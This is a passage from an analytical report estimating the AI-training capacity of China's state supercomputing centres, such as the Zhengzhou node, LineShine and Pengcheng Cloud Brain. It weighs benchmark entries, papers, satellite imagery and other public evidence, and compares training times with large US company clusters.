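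Sun blurred this difference when he told the newspaper that Zhengzhou's central position suited large-model training because training is sensitive to delay. The location helps users in other cities reach the node, but it has almost no effect on how quickly accelerators in the same hall communicate.

Developers can train a model across a few sites, as Google did with its first Gemini models, using several data centers linked by its own fast network. They can also have each site train separately for many steps before combining the results, though this may change how well the model learns. Both methods work best with a small number of large, similar clusters. They would not make 250,000 cards with different speeds, software, owners and schedules work as a single machine, because in ordinary training the fastest cards would sit idle much of the time until the slowest finished.

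### Pengcheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain

The other main state AI platform belongs to Pengcheng Laboratory, a government-backed research institute in Shenzhen. The lab is separate from the city's national supercomputing center and uses Huawei's Ascend accelerators instead of CPUs or Hygon chips. Its Cloud Brain II, introduced in 2020, had 4,096 Ascend 910 chips and an FP16 peak of about one exaflop. That is equivalent to roughly 1,000 H100s, or about a fiftieth of the estimate for the Zhengzhou node.

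Despite its size, Cloud Brain has a clearer record of training language models than any of the national supercomputing centers. In 2021 researchers from Huawei and the laboratory trained PanGu-α, a family of Chinese language models with up to 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 Ascend chips. Later that year the laboratory and the internet company Baidu released ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a language model with 260 billion parameters.

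Cloud Brain's present scale is much less certain. The laboratory planned a successor, Cloud Brain III, with about 16 exaflops. If that figure refers to FP16, the full system would be equivalent to some 16,000 H100s, with more 16-bit capacity than LineShine and about a third as much as the Zhengzhou node. But the plan doesn't establish how many accelerators the laboratory has installed.

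## What evidence can outsiders use, and how far can each kind be trusted?

Benchmark entries and technical papers are the best public evidence about the hardware of China's national supercomputers, because outsiders can check their figures against one another. Satellite images can show roughly how much power a large site uses. Official announcements are usually reliable about whether a machine exists but less reliable about its size. No public source shows how the centers divide their machines' time, or how much of it goes to military work.

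### Benchmark entries

A machine's operators run the TOP500 test themselves and submit the result. They want a high rank, but a false entry would be hard to keep consistent with other published details. For example, LineShine's 13,789,440 cores divide exactly into nodes of 608 cores, the number in the technical papers. A mistyped total would have only about a 1 in 608 chance of dividing exactly.

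Even experts make mistakes in copying such figures. Dongarra published a report on LineShine the day it entered the list, and one of its tables gives 13,698,720 cores, which is exactly 604 per node. The report also gives each processor 32 gigabytes of fast memory (HBM) in one place and 64 in another, though 64 is clearly the total for a node with two processors. It lists two HPCG scores, 22.0 and 21.0 petaflops. These errors don't affect the main findings, but anyone who took a single number from the report could easily pick a wrong one.

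Researchers also use TOP500 entries to work out how many AI chips a machine has. Pilz and colleagues divided the number of accelerator cores in an entry by the number of cores per chip, and tested the method on machines with known chip counts. The method doesn't work for New Sunway or Tianhe-3, which their builders kept off the list, probably for fear of sanctions.

### Scientific papers

Papers contain details that press releases usually leave out. The 14 entries for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes that used LineShine are especially useful because entrants have to describe how they measured their results. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.34 trillion atoms of a magnetic material. It states that the simulation ran on 20,480 nodes in FP64, and it counts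 operations for the whole program. The simulation reached 48.5 petaflops, about 2 percent of those nodes' peak. The paper also mentions that the processor has no large cache shared by all its cores, which slows programs that reuse data.

The prizes reward size and speed, so authors have a reason to emphasize their most impressive figures. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that ran on LineShine and calculated the behavior of electrons in silicon. The program sustained 157.9 petaflops overall and peaked at 1.31 exaflops in one step. Both figures are labeled correctly, but a journalist who quoted only the peak would overstate the program's overall speed about eightfold.

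Two of Xu's coauthors, including Torsten Hoefler, work at ETH Zurich. Foreign coauthors make an invented result less likely, though it's unclear from the paper whether these two ran the program on LineShine themselves.

Papers can also point to machines that receive little publicity. Xu and colleagues include in a table of earlier records a 2024 simulation of ten million atoms that ran at 34.8 petaflops on a machine they call only "Sugon". The entry names the machine's supplier but not its site or size.

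A paper describes a machine as it was when its authors used it, which may be why Chen and colleagues call 20,480 nodes the "full-scale machine" while *CerebroSim* gives 22,680.

### Checking LineShine's core count

News reports often repeat an error from an earlier article. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, wrote that LineShine had 20,480 nodes, two processors per node and 304 cores per processor, for a total of "more than 2.45 million" cores. Those figures don't fit together:

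- 20,480 nodes × 2 processors = 40,960 processors
- 40,960 processors × 304 cores = 12,451,840 cores

The multiplication proves that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one. If the total were right, each processor would have only about 60 cores. At the LX2's speed per core, the machine would then peak at about 0.49 exaflops in FP64, less than a quarter of what it sustained on HPL. Chen and colleagues give 12.45 million cores for the same 20,480 nodes, so the total is wrong, probably because someone dropped its first digit.

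Tom's Hardware and TechNode printed the same wrong total. TechNode credits the Chinese outlet Jiwei, and the two articles probably share an origin, so neither independently confirms the other.

TechNode also presents 1.54 exaflops as LineShine's performance, but that is the 16-bit speed of the satellite-image training run, not an HPL score. A reader can't catch this mistake by multiplying and has to find the paper that the number came from.

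### State media and company announcements

Chinese state media and suppliers have an interest in making machines sound large. Local officials want investment, Sugon wants customers, and the central government wants to show that American controls have failed. Their reports are still useful for dates, locations and the names of the organizations involved, because inventing those details would be embarrassing.

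The number of accelerators is more doubtful. Sugon gave a figure of 100,000 for Zhengzhou, and the state planning agency later said "tens of thousands". Both figures are official, so outsiders can't use official status to decide which is more accurate.

Missing details are a more common problem than false claims. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, or give a speed without its number format. Some combine several data centers into one total, and others give the number of server racks, which outsiders can't easily convert into chips.

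National totals seem more consistent. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788 exaflops in FP16 for June 2025. The market research firm IDC estimated 725 exaflops at the end of 2024 and projected 1,037 a year later. A straight line between IDC's two figures gives about 880 for June, 12 percent more than the official figure. The agreement is reassuring, but the government and IDC may have relied on the same suppliers' reports.

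### Checking Sugon's speed claim

Sugon said that a scaleX cluster of 10,240 accelerators reaches "over 5 EFLOPS", without naming the number format. Dividing 5 × 10¹⁸ by 10,240 gives about 488 trillion operations per second for each accelerator. Readers can work out which format Sugon meant by comparing this figure with the published speeds of the accelerators in CNIS.

| Format Sugon might have meant | Speed needed per accelerator (teraflops) | CNIS accelerator (teraflops) | Ratio |
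|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 488 | 32.7 | 14.9 |
| FP32 | 488 | 65.5 | 7.5 |
| FP16 | 488 | 470 | 1.04 |

If Sugon's figure counts FP64 operations, its accelerator would have to be about seven times as fast as an Nvidia H200, which is not believable. If it counts FP16 operations, the accelerator's speed would be within 4 percent of CNIS's. Sugon could also have counted 8-bit operations, which chips usually perform twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Its accelerators would then reach only about 244 teraflops in FP16, roughly half the speed of CNIS's. That is possible, but the close match at 16 bits would then be a coincidence.

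This check gives Sugon's figure only limited support, because CNIS is probably made of Sugon's own hardware and both numbers may come from the same specification sheet. The match identifies the format, but it doesn't show that either chip reaches its advertised speed in practice or confirm how many accelerators Sugon installed. Using 488 teraflops instead of 470 raises the estimate for 100,000 accelerators from 47,500 H100-equivalents to 49,300, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the number of accelerators.

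### Procurement notices and company filings

Institutions are often more candid in procurement notices than in press releases, because suppliers can't bid unless the buyer describes what it needs. The 2023 notice stating that only the Tianjin center offered MT-3000 nodes was written to justify a purchase, not for publicity. It is some of the best evidence that Tianhe-3 is in Tianjin rather than Guangzhou.

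Documents about future projects are much weaker evidence because they show what developers hoped to buy, not what they installed. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on investment documents, tenders and filings. One county in Xinjiang accounted for 80,500 of the 115,000 planned chips. The United States restricts the sale of these chips to China, so the developers would have had to get around the controls or leave much of the plan unbuilt. Developers may also exaggerate their plans to attract money or local support.

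Filings made at the end of construction are better evidence, though they usually cover the building rather than the computers. In September 2026 a local government in Inner Mongolia announced a "completion acceptance filing" for a building at Huawei's Horinger data center. The research institute Epoch AI assumed that installing the servers would take another three months.

Sugon and Hygon are listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, so they have to publish accounts. These can show whether sales are growing fast enough to make a large delivery plausible. But revenue from servers, chips and services doesn't directly show how many accelerators were sold, and it doesn't show where they went.

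### The AI supercomputer dataset

Pilz and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, combined many of these sources into one dataset. They searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day periods, and found more than 20,000 websites. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract the names of possible machines and their chip counts. After the team removed duplicates, about 2,500 candidates remained.

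The researchers then checked the candidates by hand, looking for each machine's chips, speed, owner, location and starting date. They added machines from the TOP500, papers about AI models and existing lists of Chinese systems. Two Chinese-language analysts also searched separately. A machine qualified if, when it started up, it had at least 1 percent of the speed of the world's leading AI supercomputer. The researchers used 470 of the 825 entries in their main analysis, leaving out planned machines, probable duplicates, doubtful reports and systems that might be spread over several sites.

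The team estimates that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing capacity. It reached this range by comparing the combined 16-bit speed of its Chinese entries with IDC's national totals. The share was 14 percent in 2020, fell to 10 percent in 2023 and rose to 20 percent in 2024. IDC's totals include chips outside large clusters, so the dataset's coverage of AI supercomputers is probably somewhat higher.

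The dataset's coverage is very uneven. It includes about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China, and 8,000 of the 310,000 recent Nvidia chips that the internet company ByteDance reportedly owned. State centers publish papers and hold opening ceremonies, while companies have less reason to disclose their clusters. The dataset could therefore overstate the state's share of Chinese capacity.

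The public version of Epoch AI's GPU clusters dataset leaves out the names of the Chinese machines and the links, and rounds every number to one significant figure. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data. Pilz and colleagues explain that Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) adds that attention from American think tanks had reportedly made Chinese organizations less open.

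This protects the sources but makes the data hard for outsiders to check. A machine listed with 10,000 chips could have from 9,500 to almost 15,000. One probable mistake is still visible because the paper includes totals for each type of chip. It counts 160,000 MT-3000s, the same number as The Next Platform's poorly supported estimate, which the researchers may well have reused. Their table also lists the MT-3000's share of 16-bit performance as 0.0 percent, although 160,000 of them would have nearly as much as the New Sunway chips, which are listed at 0.6 percent.

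Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* page now describes the dataset as "deprecated" and directs readers to a newer database of AI data centers. The old dataset relied mainly on company statements and media reports. For the new one, Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to check those claims independently, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

### Satellite images and power supply

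Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center gives a rough measure of the computing inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts make the estimate:

1. They identify the cooling units in a high-resolution image, count the fans and measure their diameter.
2. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
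3. They multiply by the number of units and subtract an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies. The result is the power available to the computers.
4. They work out which chips the owner probably installed, and divide the power by what each chip and its share of the server would use.

Moving fans leave colored traces in satellite images because the sensors record different colors at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these traces, along with water vapor and parked cars, to estimate when each building at Huawei's Horinger site in China began operating.

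| Date | Buildings in operation | Computer power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81,000 |

Epoch AI bases these H100-equivalents on 8-bit rather than 16-bit speed. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so 16-bit speeds would give about the same figures if Huawei's chips have the same ratio.

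The power estimate is more reliable than the chip count. To get the chip count, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei used two particular Ascend models and that 76 percent of the racks were occupied, a figure reported for the surrounding development zone. If every rack were full, which a satellite image can't confirm or rule out, the estimate would rise from 81,000 chips to about 107,000.

The method has worked well in at least one case. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

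Analysts who estimated the power use of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin from its cooling equipment mistook one kind of equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. They now expect an estimate of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. But they adjusted their model to fit known sites, so its errors at unfamiliar ones could be larger.

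The national centers are hard to assess from satellite images and permits. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts. The Zhengzhou node sends its heat into lake water, so counting cooling fans could greatly understate its power use. Chinese substations are often inside plain buildings, so a site's electricity supply is harder to judge from above. Local governments also differ in which permits they publish.

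Zhengzhou's power supply could still be a useful test of Sugon's claim. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 47,500 H100-equivalents estimated for Zhengzhou would need about 100 megawatts for the computers alone. Hygon's accelerators may be more or less efficient than Huawei's, but a supply of only 30 megawatts would be strong evidence against 100,000 working cards.

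According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the new database covered 99 sites in late November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that these hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most are in the United States. Only three of the 86 sites on Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on an earlier version of the database, were Chinese. Globaia attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify, not to a low level of construction in China.

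*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite imagery as only one layer of evidence for checking future AI agreements. That is sensible, because a picture of a cooling tower doesn't show which chips a data center contains or who is using them.

### Estimates of chip and memory output

Analysts can also estimate how many working chips China's factories can make, then cap that number by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since a modern AI accelerator is of little use without fast memory. They can use this estimate to identify impossible claims about a machine even when nobody knows where it is.

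By this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, in large part because it has less high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia has an estimated 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, a gap that should narrow to 11 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as it gets from domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, so an error in the smuggling estimate would not change the general conclusion.

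Some authors use such estimates to argue for a policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, supports keeping the export controls. Its *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That would require Huawei to start from less than 0.5 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2027. Epoch AI's "less than 4 percent" is for a different year, so both could be right, but the Council's figure makes Huawei look much weaker. Chinese officials have an incentive to make Huawei look stronger.

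The newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's total compute. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the supply of chips, and a companion article estimated demand. Both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the two authors did not share their numbers until they had finished. The second author warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. The supply estimate also includes a count of 1,495,352 Nvidia H20 chips, which is far more precise than anyone outside the company could know.

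These studies are less informative about the national centers because most focus on Huawei and Nvidia. LineShine uses a processor of uncertain origin, and the Zhengzhou node appears to use Hygon accelerators. Together the two machines would need roughly 760,000 stacks of HBM if Zhengzhou has all 100,000 cards. A reliable estimate of China's HBM production could show whether domestic factories were able to supply that many, but it would not include foreign memory the builders had stockpiled.

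### Leaks

A leak may contain information that no organization would willingly publish, but the leaker can choose what to include. The unnamed American source behind the reports of exascale HPL runs in March 2021 was largely right about New Sunway, since a research team later used enough of its nodes to reach the reported speed. No published paper has confirmed the same for Tianhe-3.

A more recent example is a transcript attributed to Liang, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, that discusses Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's computing resources. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compared several technical claims with papers, company disclosures and supply-chain data. It examined, for example, whether the delivery company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, as Meituan said it had.

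Such a comparison can show that a statement is technically possible, but not that the transcript is genuine, since a well-informed forger would also use plausible numbers. Outsiders can't yet check the most valuable claims, which are those that go beyond public information.

Internal files from a supercomputing center could be much more informative than an interview. Job records might show which organizations used the machine, for how long and with which programs. But a thief selling such files would have reason to exaggerate their contents, and a genuine sample would not prove that the rest was authentic.

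### Military work, computing time and unknown machines

Public sources contain almost nothing about classified work. Two researchers on the magnetism paper, including one who led the work, belong to the graduate school of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. The paper shows that researchers from the school work with people who have access to LineShine. It is not evidence of weapons work on the machine, because it is about magnetic patterns that might be useful in low-power electronics. The lack of published weapons simulations is very weak evidence that none have been run, because nobody would submit one for a prize.

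Outsiders also don't know how the centers divide computing time. A paper may describe a few hours on the whole machine without mentioning what ran during the rest of the year. Satellite images can show that a site is busy from the heat it produces, but not whether it is running a weather forecast, a language model or a weapons simulation. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses even the American data centers it has studied closely.

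AI developers' disclosures provide little evidence about the centers. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40 percent of leading models. Among the notable developers it examined, only the Chinese company Zhipu had disclosed in its training documentation that it used Huawei's Ascend chips. A national center could have trained some of the models whose hardware is undisclosed, and the public record would not show it.

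Outsiders can't identify some machines. China's domestic ranking includes some fast systems without giving their names or owners. Pilz and colleagues searched their dataset for the machines behind China's 25 largest known training runs. They found no plausible match for nine of the runs. For another eight, they found a suitable machine but couldn't confirm that the developer had used it.

In those cases, the finished model was public. If a machine has produced no public model, paper or benchmark score, researchers may have no reason to look for it. Estimates of national chip production can put an upper limit on the total computing capacity of such machines, but they can't show whether the unaccounted-for chips are in a military laboratory or an ordinary company's data center.

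## How much AI training could the state sites support?

If the full Zhengzhou node is as fast as it appears, it could do the arithmetic for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 80 days. LineShine would need almost a year. A run of that size is enough to train models as large as several leading Chinese ones, but is far smaller than the largest American runs. Whether the sites could support a training run depends most on the size of the model, then on how fast Zhengzhou's accelerators are and how much of their peak speed the run could use.

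### The calculation

The time needed for a training run follows from a simple formula:

Training days = total operations ÷ (peak 16-bit speed × utilization × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. For a language model, total operations are roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and calculating the gradients takes about four more operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of parameters includes only those active for each token.

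LineShine's peak 16-bit speed is 10.9 exaflops. At 30 percent utilization it would sustain about 3.3 exaflops, or 2.8 × 10²³ operations a day, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 350 days. The table gives the same calculation for four machines. Halving the utilization or reserving half the machine for other users would double the time, so one column covers both.

| Machine | Peak FP16 (exaflops) | H100-equivalents | Days at 30% | Days at 15%, or at 30% on half the machine | Days at 15% on half the machine |
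|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Sunway | 5.9 | 6,000 | 650 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| LineShine | 10.9 | 11,000 | 350 | 700 | 1,400 |
| CNIS | 21.2 | 21,400 | 180 | 360 | 730 |
| Zhengzhou, 100,000 cards | 47 | 47,500 | 82 | 160 | 330 |

The Zhengzhou row assumes that every card matches those in CNIS. CNIS is probably part of the Zhengzhou machine, so the two rows should not be added. New Sunway's peak is for 107,520 nodes. Tianhe-3 is too poorly documented to include in the table, but 110,000 of its chips would have a peak of about 3.6 exaflops, lower than that of any machine listed.

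Some of these times are too long to be practical. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can finish sooner. In nine months at 30 percent utilization, LineShine could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations and the full Zhengzhou node about 3.3 × 10²⁶. At 15 percent utilization on half of each machine, the limits fall to 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 8.2 × 10²⁵.

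A government could ignore the economics, since the electricity would not be prohibitively expensive. If LineShine drew as much power as it did on the HPL benchmark, a 350-day run would use about 355 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $28 million at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. But the center would have to turn away all its other users for a year to train a model that might be out of date by the time it was finished.

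### Is 30 percent realistic?

For LineShine and New Sunway, 15 percent is closer than 30 percent to what researchers have achieved. The satellite-image model reached about 16 percent on LineShine, and BaGuaLu reached about 19 percent on New Sunway. To reach 30 percent, LineShine would have to run about twice as fast as in its best published training result.

Some evidence suggests the chips can do better. In their flame simulation, Guo and colleagues measured the neural-network part separately on New Sunway and on a 256-node pilot system with LineShine's LX2 processors. It reached 40 percent of peak on New Sunway and almost 43 percent on the pilot. But that part ran only inference, which avoids much of the work and communication that slow training.

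CNIS's capacity for AI training is harder to judge because its published training run used FP32. The accelerators reached 36 percent of their FP32 peak, or about 23 teraflops each. Thirty percent of their FP16 peak would be 141 teraflops, six times as much, but their memory would be no faster. A language model should still run at well above 23 teraflops per card, since training one requires no second derivatives and 16-bit data take up half the space. At only 23 teraflops each, 100,000 cards would take about 500 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

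Smaller batches would lower utilization on CNIS, as they do on LineShine. CNIS's speed fell from 1,048 to 603 petaflops when a smaller, fixed batch was spread over the whole machine, according to *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. Language-model developers using 100,000 cards might lose speed in the same way.

The formula leaves out stoppages. Epoch AI notes that large AI data centers draw only 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A new machine with a new network is unlikely to do better in its first year. Thirty percent is therefore a reasonable target for an experienced team on the Zhengzhou node, and 15 percent is a better guess for a first attempt.

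Utilization would probably be somewhat higher on half a machine than on all of it, because fewer processors have to exchange data. The last column of the table may therefore be too pessimistic.

### What leading models needed

No Chinese developer is known to have needed as many as 10²⁶ operations to train any of the models below. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of 10²⁶. The other figures are estimates by Epoch AI, except the one for Grok 4, which Epoch AI gives separately as the largest known training run. All the times assume 30 percent utilization of the whole machine.

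| Model | Developer | Operations | Days on LineShine | Days on CNIS | Days on the Zhengzhou node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 3 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 88 | 46 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 530 | 270 | 120 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,800 | 910 | 410 |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The figure for Doubao-pro is much more certain because Epoch AI could use the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

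Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Its total training compute cannot be calculated without the number of training tokens, but assumed token counts give a range. With 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as K2 used, K3 would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The Zhengzhou node could do that in 15 days and LineShine in 66. Moonshot would have needed to train K3 on 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

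Memory would not be a limit either. K3's 2.78 trillion total parameters, at 16 bytes each, would fill about 44 terabytes, the memory of roughly 700 CNIS accelerators. The intermediate results of each training step would take additional memory, but the node has tens of thousands of accelerators.

American developers have moved further ahead. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest runs of late 2026 take roughly 4 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations. The Zhengzhou node would need about a decade to complete one. This is only an extrapolation, since companies rarely disclose how much compute they use to train their newest models, but it would have to be too high by a factor of more than ten for the node to finish such a run within nine months.

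The calculation also covers only the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. *Kimi K2* describes such a stage. Generating those attempts is inference, which depends more on memory speed, so this stage would favor LineShine over New Sunway.

### Which assumptions change the answer most?

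Whether a state center could train a large language model depends most on which model. Training Grok 4 took about 170 times as many operations as training Kimi K2, a far larger difference than any reasonable disagreement about the hardware.

For a given model, the speed of the Zhengzhou cards is the most important unknown. The next table starts from the 82-day estimate and changes one assumption at a time.

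| Assumption changed for the Zhengzhou node | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| 60,000 cards instead of 100,000 | 137 |
| Each card reaches 244 teraflops instead of 470 | 158 |
| 15 percent utilization instead of 30 | 164 |
| Half the cards reserved for other users | 164 |
| Cards as slow as ChinaTalk's average for Hygon | 235 |

The 244-teraflop case applies if Sugon counted 8-bit operations when it advertised the speed of its clusters. The last row comes from ChinaTalk's estimate that Hygon has sold 160,000 AI chips worth 26,560 H100-equivalents, or about 0.17 H100s per chip, compared with 0.475 for a CNIS accelerator. At ChinaTalk's rate, 100,000 cards would equal only 16,600 H100s, and the Zhengzhou node would not be much larger than LineShine.

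The higher figure is more likely for Zhengzhou. ChinaTalk measures chips by their 8-bit speed, and its average works out at about 330 trillion operations per second. A CNIS accelerator exceeds that even at 16 bits, where chips are usually half as fast, so ChinaTalk was probably counting an older Hygon product. The number of cards is also in doubt, because Zhengzhou alone would account for almost two-thirds of ChinaTalk's figure of 160,000 for Hygon's total chip sales. ChinaTalk may have missed recent deliveries, or some of the Zhengzhou cards may come from other companies.

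Several unfavorable assumptions could also be true together. If there were 60,000 cards, with half of them reserved and the rest running at 15 percent utilization, the run would take about 550 days.

Using 8-bit arithmetic would help American machines more. Tech Buzz China notes that DeepSeek trains in FP8, an 8-bit format, but the published specifications of the CNIS accelerators list no FP8 speed. If these accelerators have to train at 16 bits, about 24,000 H100s could match the full Zhengzhou node on paper by running in FP8, which doubles their 16-bit speed.

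A state team could get a better model from the same machine if it could reproduce more efficient methods. Moonshot reports that K3 used computing about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Some of the methods behind that gain are in public technical reports, but making them work on unfamiliar chips is harder than learning about them.

### How do the state machines compare with company clusters?

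The Zhengzhou node is large for a known Chinese site but small compared with the biggest American ones. The company figures below come from Epoch AI's database as of late November 2026, its profile of Huawei's Horinger site, and its *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

| Site | Owner or operator | H100-equivalents | Computer power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
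| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 |
| Zhengzhou node | Sugon | 47,500 | not published |
| Zhangbei | Alibaba | 32,000 | 169 |
| LineShine | Shenzhen center | 11,000 | 42 |

Colossus 2, a single site run by an American company, has about 31 times the capacity of the Zhengzhou node and 130 times that of LineShine. It has over 20 times the capacity of the Zhengzhou node and all the known machines of China's national centers combined. At 30 percent utilization, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three days.

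Epoch AI's figures are based on 8-bit speed, while those for Zhengzhou and LineShine use 16-bit speed. The choice makes little difference for most Nvidia chips. Using the LX2's 8-bit integer speed would raise LineShine's figure to about 22,000 H100-equivalents, but the 16-bit figure is a better guide to training.

Horinger, one of the Chinese company sites, is still growing from its present capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects another building to open in late December 2026 and bring the site to 104,000, and projects 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI also puts Horinger at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, but that figure matches the expected 104,000. The present capacity is about 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's.

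Estimates of a site's computing power can change greatly when analysts know its power supply but not its chips. Epoch AI previously put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, four times the current estimate of 32,000. The lower estimate assumes that the site uses Nvidia H20s, which have about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. The site would need about 210,000 H20s to reach that total. The H100-equivalent figure greatly understates how well such a site can run models, and Alibaba may well use it mainly for that.

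The largest clusters available to Chinese companies may be abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies can access about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers, and says the biggest uncertainty in that figure is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI lists one Johor data center, DayOne Nusajaya, at 280,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, but does not name its user. If a Chinese company rents most of that site, it has several times the computing power there that the Zhengzhou node could offer.

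The Zhengzhou node, which Sugon completed in July 2026, is about two and a half years behind the largest American AI data centers. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Epoch AI's trend line stood at 93,000 H100-equivalents. Extending that line backward puts the record at Zhengzhou's level in early 2024.

### How much do the state sites matter?

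By capacity alone, the state sites are a small part of Chinese AI. The Zhengzhou node, LineShine, New Sunway and Tianhe-3 together have about 68,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The four machines would make up about 2.4 percent of the central estimate, or just under 4 percent excluding computing rented abroad. They would make up about 6 percent of IDC's projection for the end of 2025, which Tao reports.

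A company the size of ByteDance or Alibaba could pay for another node like Zhengzhou's out of its normal budget if it could get the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion. At the same cost per H100-equivalent, the Zhengzhou node would have cost about $3.8 billion. ByteDance planned to invest up to $70 billion in 2026, according to a Moody's analysis reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Alibaba's capital spending in a single quarter was 67.7 billion yuan, or about $10 billion. Not all of this money buys AI chips.

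Government machines used to matter much more. In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge. By March 2025 Colossus was more than 50 times as fast. New Sunway had a higher 16-bit peak than Summit, so in 2021 it was a serious AI machine by world standards, at least on paper. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year between 2019 and 2025, compared with 1.9 for the public sector. At those rates, the ratio between them nearly triples every three years.

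People who take the state sites more seriously can answer that capacity is the wrong measure. The sites use Chinese processors, the government can direct their work, and they are largely outside the company accounts and sales figures that analysts use to track AI. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, describes a "state-directed campaign" in which AI infrastructure serves both economic and military aims.

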